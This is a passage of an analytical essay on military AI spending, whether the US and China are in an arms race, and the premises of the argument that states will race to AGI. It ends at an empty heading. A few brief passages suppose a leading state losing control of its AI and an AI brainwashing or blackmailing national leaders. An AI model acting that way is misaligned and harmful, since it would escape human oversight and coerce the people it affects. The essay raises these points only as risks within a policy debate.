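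The nine projects were not much like weapons programmes. Most were university groups studying how minds work, with grants from agencies such as DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. Two Chinese brain-research projects had worked with a military medical academy. The two that came closest were Cyc, which had done terrorism analysis for American defence agencies, and Soar, whose affiliated company advertised military applications. In both cases, people trying to build general intelligence had found narrow military uses for their work, so neither is an example of a weapon developing into a general system.

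Singapore's main defence research agency ran an AGI project that was listed in the 2017 survey, but the project seemed to stop when its leader left. By 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign in public sources that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

The survey didn't cover secret programmes, so it couldn't rule them out. Its data show how easily outsiders can miss a project. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence at the time, although these seem to have been ordinary private ventures that hadn't yet launched their websites.

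In 2020, DeepMind and OpenAI were already among the four largest projects, and the survey recorded no military connection for either. Google, which owns DeepMind, now supplies models to the Pentagon, and OpenAI has a Pentagon contract, so both projects would now count as having military links under the survey's broad definition. The typical link in 2020 was a military grant to a university, but armed forces now mostly buy products that companies have already built for other customers.

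### Money and computing power

The Pentagon's AI budget mostly pays for using AI and for building the machines that carry it. The fiscal 2027 requests for Maven, its companion platform and the CCA total less than $5 billion. Including every drone and robotic boat would make the total much larger, but most of that money would buy vehicles. In 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

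Commercial plans are much larger. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced that they intended to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, more than twenty-five times the Maven and CCA requests combined. The money may not all be spent, and data centres are used to serve customers as well as to train new models, but the figure covers only one group of companies.

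The gap in computing power has a similar cause. By a common rule of thumb, training an LLM takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of word fragments it learns from. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 300 billion fragments, which gives about 3 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, more than a thousand times as many. One processor performing 10^15 useful operations per second would need roughly 16,000 years to complete them.

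No weapon described so far needs training on that scale. Lockheed's dogfighting agent, for example, could train on rented servers. A defence company has no reason to buy as much computing power as a frontier laboratory for such a job, so an ordinary weapons programme is unlikely to acquire the resources for AGI by accident.

A government could still decide to pay for AGI directly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once predicted that governments would probably put more resources into superhuman AI than any private company once they became serious about it, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is There An AGI Race Between Nations & Private Tech Companies?*. The United States spends several hundred billion dollars a year on defence, so it could afford a very large project. Current spending reflects the Pentagon's priorities, which could change. But a state that set up or seized a laboratory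 to build AGI would be pursuing it deliberately, which is different from having a weapon develop into it.

### How military customers could steer commercial AI

The best way to defend the original argument is to drop the claim that a fighter jet or a targeting program will become AGI, and to argue instead that armed forces can shape AGI through the companies trying to build it.

Funding is one way a weapons programme could contribute to AGI. A $200 million contract is small compared with a frontier laboratory's data-centre plans, but it could pay for a sizeable team. If that team gets better at training agents to plan long operations against an opponent, the company could use the same techniques in its main model. Early funding can also have effects long after it ends. Apple's assistant Siri, for example, grew out of DARPA-funded research.

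Armed forces also have data and problems that companies can't get elsewhere. A classified record of a campaign might show what commanders knew, what they ordered and how the enemy responded. Few commercial datasets contain long chains of decisions made against an opponent who was trying to deceive the decision-makers. Training a model on such records might improve its general ability to plan, but it might also make the model more inclined to treat other parties as enemies. Secrecy limits this route, because a company can't freely use classified material to train a model that it sells to the public.

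Government customers have already steered some AI development. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models it had built for American national-security customers using their feedback. It said these models refused less often when working with classified information. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" wording in contracts pushes other suppliers in a similar direction.

These cases show military customers changing how a general model behaves and what it is allowed to do, but they don't show a military customer making a model general. Military influence would be greater if a laboratory changed the training of its main model to suit defence work, but laboratories publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether any has done so.

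## What an arms race is, and whether military AI is one

If the United States and China were in an arms race, their armed forces would have more money and more reason to steer AI laboratories. But an arms race is a specific kind of competition, and two countries can both spend heavily on military AI without being in one.

### The parts of an arms race

An arms race is a competition in which two or more rivals build military capability unusually fast, each at least partly in response to what the others build. The strategist Colin Gray gave a similar definition in *The Arms Race Phenomenon* (1971).

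The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War had all of these parts. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which made older battleships much less useful. Germany passed a law in 1908 to build its own battleships faster, and in 1909 British ministers cited German shipbuilding when they authorised up to eight new battleships in one year.

Technology races, competition over adoption and modernisation can all resemble arms races. In a technology race, rivals try to reach a milestone first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the moon landing, but the milestone need not be a weapon. In a competition over adoption, both sides can get the technology, and the side that uses it better wins. France had roughly as many tanks as Germany in 1940, but Germany equipped its tanks with radios and massed them in armoured divisions. Modernisation doesn't require a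 rival, since an army may replace thirty-year-old trucks because they keep breaking down.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described how two states react to each other with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of armament, and dx/dt is how fast the first state's level is changing. The term ky represents fear. The more arms the second state has, the faster the first one builds, and k sets how strongly it reacts. The term −ax represents the burden of the arms the first state already has, which cost money and tire taxpayers. The constant g covers every reason to arm that doesn't depend on the rival's arsenal, such as ambition or an old grievance over territory. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants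 for the second state.

Suppose the two states are identical, with a = b = 0.3, k = l = 0.2 and g = h = 10, and both start with no arms. Each begins by adding 10 units a year. When both have 100 units, fear adds 20 a year (0.2 × 100), the burden removes 30 (0.3 × 100) and grievance adds 10. These changes cancel out, so both states settle at 100 units.

If k and l rise to 0.4, then at 100 units fear adds 40 a year while the burden still removes 30, and each side grows by 20 a year. Growth keeps speeding up from there.

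| Years since the start | Arms on each side, k = l = 0.2 | Arms on each side, k = l = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 | 172 |
| 20 | 86 | 639 |
| 50 | 99 | 14,741 |

In general, the build-up settles if ab is greater than kl, that is, if the two states' burdens outweigh their fears. No real state could sustain the build-up in the last column for long, because it would run out of money or its government would change course. The equations also leave out strategy, and Richardson said they describe what people would do if they did not stop to think.

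The model is most useful here for showing that both sides can build up without reacting to each other. If k and l are zero and everything else stays the same, each side still builds up and settles at about 33 units (10 ÷ 0.3). For the first few years, an observer who had only the two spending totals would see both rising and could easily call it an arms race. Evidence that the United States and China are both spending more on military AI therefore isn't enough to show an arms race. That also requires separate evidence of a reaction.

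### The American build-up

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office set up in 2025, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration requested up to $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total defence request at $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than in 2026. That would be the largest increase since the Korean War, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*.

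Nearly all of the autonomous-warfare money, $53.6 billion, would go to the Drone Dominance programme, and much of it would pay for things other than AI. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* divides the $53.6 billion into $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics in contested areas, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" and $4.3 billion for institutions and staff. Hegseth wants to move from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions.

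Congress had enacted none of this by early December 2026. The $53.6 billion is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House has passed a budget resolution that allows $60 billion for all of defence, mostly for munitions and the costs of current conflicts (MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*, 2026). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill "is not going to happen", though he thought about $100 billion might have better prospects (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*). Democrats will control both chambers from January (Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026), which makes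 a party-line Republican bill even harder to pass.

The ordinary spending bills, neither of which is law, offer much less. The figures below come from the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

| Budget | Money for DAWG | Compared with fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Received in fiscal 2026 | $0.226 billion | 1 |
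| Administration's request for 2027 | up to $54.6 billion | about 240 times |
| House committee's bill | $1 billion | about 4 times |
| Senate committee's bill | $3 billion in additional money | about 13 times |

Even the House figure would mean unusually fast growth, though from a very small base. The Pentagon may also find money elsewhere. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, has said it would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons if Congress rejects the package.

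Hegseth's other plan is an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on September 30, 2026. It would be a combatant command, which normally runs operations in one region or for one function, but it would also have some of the Army, Navy and Air Force's powers to buy equipment. Congress still has to approve it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. A Pentagon memo of December 3 calls for naming a proposed leader by early January and setting up the command by October 2027, but support for it in this year's defence policy bill looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

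If Congress does create the command, the command could keep spending high for reasons unrelated to China. A four-star officer with a staff and a buying budget would have a professional interest in more drones every year. In Richardson's equation, that pressure would be part of g.

### China's "intelligentized warfare"

Chinese military writers describe a progression from mechanised warfare, which depends on engines and armour, to "informatized" warfare, which depends on sensors and networks, and then to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps run weapons and make command decisions. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that intelligent warfare was on the horizon.

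Procurement notices show some of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is buying. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers. But most of the organisations that won more than one contract were companies with no declared state ownership, many of them fairly young. The notices leave out classified purchases, and a count of contracts doesn't show how much the PLA spent.

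The PLA also uses commercial language models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the PLA had repeatedly requested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in tenders that year, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. No outsider appears to have verified this claim, and like the American claims about Maven's speed, it is little evidence of whether the plans are good. These purchases suggest that the PLA, like the Pentagon, gets much of its general-purpose AI from companies, but they don't show whether China's government is seeking AGI.

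It is hard to tell whether China's build-up is unusually fast. Its official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, a substantial but steady rate that would double the budget in about ten years. The official figure omits some military spending and has no public line for AI, so a rapid increase in AI spending could be hidden inside it.

### Evidence that each side reacts

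The best evidence of an American reaction to China is Replicator, a programme Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. It was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and Hicks said the aim was to overcome China's numerical advantage in ships, missiles and people. DAWG is Replicator's replacement, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also lists China first among adversaries.

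But American officials also give reasons that have little to do with Chinese weapons. A Pentagon official explained the drone request to DefenseScoop by pointing to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. The Korea Times likewise links the new command to the war in Ukraine and to a growing view inside the Pentagon that relying on very expensive weapons is unsustainable.

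The war in Ukraine makes it harder to tell whether the United States and China are in an arms race. Officers in both countries can watch the war and conclude that they need more drones, so both countries could build at the same time without reacting to each other. Most likely, both the war and the rivalry are causes. American planners learned from Ukraine that cheap drones work, and they want large numbers of them partly because of China.

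There is also evidence of a Chinese reaction, though more of it concerns ideas than purchases. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that the PLA's early thinking about military AI drew heavily on its study of American programmes, and that its strategists worried about falling a generation behind. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a newer PLA concept, multi-domain precision warfare, that would use AI and large amounts of data to find and strike weak points in American forces. The Pentagon has an interest in presenting China as a threat, but the concept is consistent with what Kania found in Chinese writing.

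China also has domestic reasons to want this software. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and its military press has complained for years that some officers can't judge a situation, make operational decisions or handle surprises. Even if the United States had no such software, a general with inexperienced officers would want it to help them make decisions.

Chinese state media follow the American programmes. Within hours of Hegseth's speech, Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) covered the new command and an American press estimate that the Pentagon wanted $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology. Evidence of a Chinese reaction, rather than just attention, would be something like an extra order of Chinese drones after the American request, with documents connecting the two. No such evidence appears to be public. The Georgetown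 contract data end sixteen months before the request, so they can't show whether China reacted to it.

Drones and the software that directs them come closest to meeting the definition. The United States and China are rivals, these are clearly weapons, the American build-up is fast even on the lower budget figures, and Replicator was an explicit response to China. A Chinese build-up in response to the American one has not been shown, so an arms race in drones is plausible but unproven. The case is weaker for military AI as a whole, which includes a lot of software for paperwork and maintenance.

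### Scharre's objection

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong description. According to the published summary of his October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget, and the United States and China are in an "adoption competition". Scharre says in the interview that working out how to use a technology usually matters more to an army than having it first or having the best version.

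His objection makes two claims, one about money and one about adoption, and the newer budget figures mainly bear on the first. One percent of the 2026 budget would be about $10 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", or 7 percent of the $1.45 trillion total request. Most of that is $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Counting only the infrastructure and the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy gives $50.5 billion, or about 3.5 percent of the total request.

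If Congress passed the whole request, Scharre's figure of 1 percent would be much too low. It is closer to the share in the bills Congress is considering. The Senate committee allocates a total of $6.2 billion out of $1.07 trillion, or 0.6 percent, to drones and counter-drone systems, and not all of that is for AI. AI in other programmes, such as Maven, would add to the share. Scharre's figure could turn out to be roughly right for 2027 too, but mostly because Congress refused to pay for a much larger build-up.

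A low share of the budget also doesn't rule out an arms race, because the definition depends on how fast a build-up grows. Cheap weapons can multiply quickly on a small share of the budget. The Pentagon's original Drone Dominance plan was to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. At that price, 1 percent of the 2026 defence budget would buy more than three million.

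The claim about adoption holds up better. Both armed forces can buy capable commercial models, so an advantage depends partly on who trains staff, connects data and changes procedures first. A very large budget doesn't guarantee fast adoption. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. But countries can compete over adoption and be in an arms race at the same time. Britain and Germany competed over gunnery and training while also competing to build battleships.

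Scharre himself warns of "an arms race in speed", in which one side automates its decisions to react faster and the other feels forced to follow. He compares it with high-frequency trading, where firms had to automate to keep up. Such a race might barely appear in a budget, since a commander could speed up a system by removing an approval step without spending anything. It would still fit Richardson's model if x and y measured how quickly each side can act, since the fear term would work the same way.

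### Whether the label can help create the race

Heather Roff argues in *The frame problem* (2019) that AI is a broad set of techniques with many civilian uses, not a weapon in itself, so it makes little sense to treat every military application as a move in an arms race. She also warns that this framing could make rivalry between states worse.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. Officials who believe they are in a race may see cooperation as helping the enemy and safety work as lost time. If their rival hears the same talk and draws the same conclusion, a race can start even though neither side was racing before.

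The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how a false belief can contribute to an arms build-up. Many American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, said that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet force was very small and the United States was ahead. The Kennedy administration still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It had other reasons, but years of alarm had made a small programme politically difficult.

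Richardson's equations suggest how much overestimating a rival's arms could matter. In the stable example, with k at 0.2 and a at 0.3, both sides settle at 100 units. Suppose each side thinks the other has 50 percent more arms than it really has. Multiplying y by 1.5 has the same effect as raising k to 0.3, which exactly cancels the burden term, so each side adds 10 units every year without end. With an error of 20 percent, both sides would settle at about 167 units.

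Errors of this size are easy to make with AI. Scharre points out that a government can count its rival's aircraft and tanks but has no good way to compare its rival's drone-swarming algorithm with its own without fighting. Officials who can't measure the other side's software may have to rely on its announcements, and a request for $54.6 billion suggests a much larger program than the $1 billion or $3 billion that Congress may provide.

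The phrase can also be used to argue for restraint. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers warned of a "global AI arms race" in an open letter supporting a ban on some autonomous weapons. Avoiding the term wouldn't necessarily ease tensions either. Hicks justified Replicator by citing the number of Chinese ships and missiles, and her argument would have been just as persuasive if nobody had called the competition an arms race.

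## The argument that states will race to AGI, premise by premise

The United States and China could have an arms race in drones without either trying to build AGI. Some writers still expect a race to AGI, and some want their own side to win it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, urges the military profession to help the "Free World" win while avoiding the dangers that superintelligence would pose even to the winner.

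Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a state races when the main aim of its policy on frontier AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers, and it tries to slow its rivals. The argument that states will behave this way has five premises:

1. Demand for military AI becomes demand for AGI.
2. The first state with AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, or leaders believe that it will.
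3. A rival's lead would be intolerable.
4. A rival is racing.
5. Racing leaves a state safer than restraint does.

The argument also assumes that somebody can build AGI fairly soon. Forecasts differ widely, even within a single collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller of RAND didn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away.

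The argument can be a prediction that states will race or advice that they should. For the prediction to hold, leaders need only believe that AGI brings a decisive advantage, that a rival is racing and that racing is safer, and find a rival's lead intolerable. The claim about military demand, however, has to be true, because it describes what armed forces want. The advice is good only if the leaders' beliefs are also true.

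False beliefs can also prevent a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who have never dealt with a superintelligence may dismiss the idea as science fiction. In that case they might not race even if the advantage were real.

### From military demand to demand for AGI

Armed forces already want general models, mostly for headquarters work. Brundage thinks slow purchasing and a preference for human control will delay military AI for a while, but that the disadvantage of being more cautious than a rival will become intolerable.

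This comes close to the premise, but wanting better AI is different from wanting to be first to AGI. Hegseth's 30-day rule, for example, is meant to get new models to military users soon after companies release them. The rule doesn't pay companies to develop AGI sooner or require them to accept more risk in doing so. The Pentagon could be eager to buy AGI without trying to speed up its development.

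Whether military demand for AI leads to a race to AGI depends mostly on whether officials believe that the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, making it disastrous to arrive second. Officials who believe this have a reason to race even if their army has no drones, so the case for racing can hold without the premise about military demand. If a race starts, it is more likely to come from beliefs about AGI than from orders for particular weapons.

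### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive advantage

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case that AI would give a decisive advantage, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He writes mainly about superintelligence, which he expects to follow quickly once AI can do AI research.

His argument starts with the claim that a state with superintelligence could run billions of copies of it as scientists and engineers, working day and night. If they worked on weapons, they might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least twenty or thirty years of ordinary progress.

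Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what a lead of that size can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly the same number of troops and tanks, or fewer, but its technology was two or three decades ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

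He also expects an industrial advantage. Once robots can do factory work, they can build more robots, and he thinks the leading economy could grow by tens of percent a year. At 30 percent a year, an economy becomes almost fourteen times larger in a decade. A state with that much industry could build millions of interceptors and billions of drones.

The Gulf War shows that an army with better technology can defeat one of similar size, but it is an imperfect comparison. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained its troops to use them, and it bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. If it had been able to destroy several American cities, the coalition might not have invaded.

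Aschenbrenner recognises that nuclear deterrence is an obstacle to dominance but thinks superintelligence would overcome it. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers that now survive by hiding. Tiny drones could cross the border undetected and sabotage missiles on the ground. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and superhuman hackers could shut down the enemy's forces. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and that even a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

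### Fearon's reply

In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will probably not end the protection nuclear weapons give. Before nuclear weapons, a state could generally destroy an enemy's cities only after defeating its army. A nuclear state can destroy them even while losing on the battlefield. This is why North Korea, with 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion.

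An attacker would therefore have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of those launched in reply. Fearon thinks the defender has good ways to counter both.

| Method of attack or defence | How advanced AI might help | What the other side could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking submarines and mobile launchers | Combine data from many sensors to find them | Use decoys, keep bombers in the air, or move submarines to large inland lakes |
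| Missile defence | Aim and coordinate very large numbers of interceptors | Use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or bombs hidden in the enemy's country beforehand |
| Cyberattack | Break into the systems that send launch orders | Disconnect those systems from outside networks and use printed random codes |

Many of these countermeasures use technology that states already have, so a government could begin them before its rival has AGI. Some are also fairly cheap, such as decoy launchers, which only have to look like the real ones an attacker must find.

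Fearon also argues that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on a real enemy. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work the first time. Suppose a strike has 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, and any one failure lets the enemy retaliate. If the failures are independent, the strike has only about a 37 percent chance of working. Planners could add backups to improve the odds, but they couldn't check the new odds without starting a nuclear war.

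Missile defence also has to meet a very high standard. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles. That rate is excellent against conventional weapons, but it would let through about three of 300 nuclear warheads.

Fearon doubts that the state ahead in AGI could safely conquer a nuclear rival, but he thinks AGI could still be dangerous and useful to armies. A state with AGI might find enemy targets faster and take territory from a country without nuclear weapons. If only one side could disable the other's communications, it could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. A partial improvement in a nuclear first strike's chances of success could also set off an expensive arms build-up.

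He also admits he has no answer if an AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He finds it hard to discuss policy usefully if an AI can have any power the laws of physics allow. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Before modern medicine, for example, viruses killed people who had no idea that viruses existed.

That reply limits how confident anyone can be in Fearon's conclusion, but it doesn't show how a state would disarm its rival. His case is strong against the methods Aschenbrenner names and weaker against ones nobody has thought of yet. It also applies only to states with a secure nuclear force. Countries with neither such a force nor an ally willing to protect them would have more reason to fear a rival's AGI.

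### How long a lead would last

A state would also need time to turn a lead in AI into weapons. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other. The US Air Force's plan for uncrewed fighters, for example, allows about six years between the first production order and a combat-ready force of 500.

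Aschenbrenner answers that robots would do most of the building. That would shorten the wait, but people would still have to build the first robot factories, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that robotics has advanced more slowly than AI software. They doubt that AI alone would allow a state to make weapons fast enough for a decisive advantage, at least in the short term. Hacking tools don't need factories, so if AI gives anyone a sudden military advantage, it will probably be in cyberwarfare first.

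Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how large the lead would have to be. Suppose AI passes through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might dominate only rivals still at level 15, rather than everyone still at level 29, as the usual picture of a race assumes. A narrow win in the race to AGI would then bring no decisive advantage, and the leader would have to stay ahead for much longer.

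Espionage makes a long lead harder to keep. A spy who copies a trained model's files gets a working model without paying to train it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level protects a laboratory from the best-equipped state hackers. They put AI companies at about level two or three. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is very poor. He thinks that China could easily steal the important algorithms or even the finished model, and that someone could explain the crucial ideas for designing a model in an hour's phone call.

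Because of the risk of theft, Aschenbrenner wants laboratories to tighten their security quickly so that the United States can keep its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the same risk makes racing less worthwhile, because a state could put in the effort to get ahead and then lose its advantage. Both can be right, since a lead is more valuable when security is better.

A state that steals a model still needs computers to run it. Brundage thinks other states will stay fairly close behind the United States by default, with computing power as their main limit. A state with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of a stolen model, so theft would shrink the lead in research without necessarily removing it. A state that is behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres, or even attack them with missiles.

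Finally, a state has a decisive advantage only if it controls its own AI. If the leading state lost control, no state would have won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very fast progress, which is the most likely way to get a large lead, also makes this loss of control more likely.

Given these doubts, a decisive advantage is possible but far from assured. Leaders might race for one anyway. Mueller argues that their beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than what the technology can do, and some American leaders talk as though the winner takes everything. According to Rendall and colleagues, President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That could refer to business as much as war, but Chinese generals have little reason to assume the milder meaning.

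### Whether a rival's lead would be intolerable

Aschenbrenner warns the United States that a Chinese lead could end freedom, perhaps for good. Past dictators always had to worry that soldiers or police would turn on them, but a ruler with obedient robots and AI that watches every citizen would not. He admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend and that they might leave other countries alone. But he thinks the history of dictatorships makes this too dangerous to rely on.

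This reasoning applies even if China is not planning a conquest. If a rival could dominate the United States whenever it liked, American safety would depend on that rival's goodwill, and a later leader might have less of it. Chinese officials can reason the same way about an American lead. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States, so Americans have some reason to fear winning the race too.

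The strength of this premise depends heavily on whether AGI would give a decisive advantage. If Fearon is right that nuclear states can still deter invasion and resist blackmail over their most important interests, a rival's lead would be harmful but survivable. The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 gives some support to both sides. The United States didn't conquer the Soviet Union in those four years, but Soviet leaders disliked the monopoly enough to speed up work on their own bomb.

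Not every government that is behind would have to race. Mueller suggests that China might be content to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first, then copying what they had learned and trying to use the technology more effectively. That plan makes sense if a short lead does little harm, but it would be terrible if a lead of a few months were enough for complete dominance.

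Calling a rival's lead "intolerable" can also obscure a comparison between dangers. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A leader who finds a rival's lead intolerable still has to decide whether it is worse than the catastrophe racing might cause, and people who agree on all the facts can decide differently.

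### Whether China is racing to AGI

China has ambitious plans for AI, but its main public policies up to 2025 concentrate on using it. The State Council's 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly aims to spread AI through industry, government and daily life. It calls for the adoption rate of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

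China's most direct official reference to AGI came in April 2023, when the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, called for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence" and preventing risks. The Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI of the kind that chatbots already use. The statement shows interest in the technology but is too short to show a plan to reach AGI before the United States.

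Publicly reported Chinese spending also doesn't look like an all-out race, at least up to 2025. A national AI investment fund started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. A month later Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, roughly a seventh of the yearly average that OpenAI and its partners announced for American data centres. These figures come from announcements and leave out other investors, and spending in both countries may have changed a lot since.

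In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They based this on how Chinese officials talk and behave in public, and on the absence of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors believe it, but technology companies also have a commercial interest in spreading it, since it helps them argue against regulation.

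Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had reached a similar view in 2025. Governments were investing fairly little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many strong models for anyone to download. The two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote the 2026 paper and both papers rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh for their picture of China.

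There is also evidence of Chinese interest in AGI. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has existed since 2020. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described AGI as only a step toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report on this new Chinese interest in superintelligence. American companies say similar things, which doesn't prove that their government is racing. But Mueller describes China's AI sector as under more central control than America's, so Chinese leaders might find it easier to turn company ambitions into a national project.

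China also has much of what it would need. Aschenbrenner pointed out in 2024 that it had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and electricity may be the hardest thing to supply for the largest data centres. He estimated that Chinese AI chips gave a half to a third as much performance for the money as American ones, which he thought would make competing more expensive but not impossible. Most of his case is about the future, though. He writes about what will happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership "wakes up to AGI", which implies he thought it hadn't yet.

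A secret AGI project would be the best evidence against Rendall and colleagues, but also the hardest to find. The lack of public signs is some evidence against a very large project, because outsiders would probably notice some of the power stations, chips and thousands of researchers it would need. It is weaker evidence against a smaller project or one that began in the past few months. On the public evidence, China is competing hard in AI, especially in applying it, but has not clearly made reaching AGI first its main aim.

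Chinese leaders have to make the same judgement about the United States. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title, and a congressional commission had earlier called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. But Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls and let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. A government whose main goal was to reach AGI first probably wouldn't do that. Still, officials in Beijing may pay more attention to the talk of a race than to the chip sales, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk can start a race.

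### The case for racing as the safer choice

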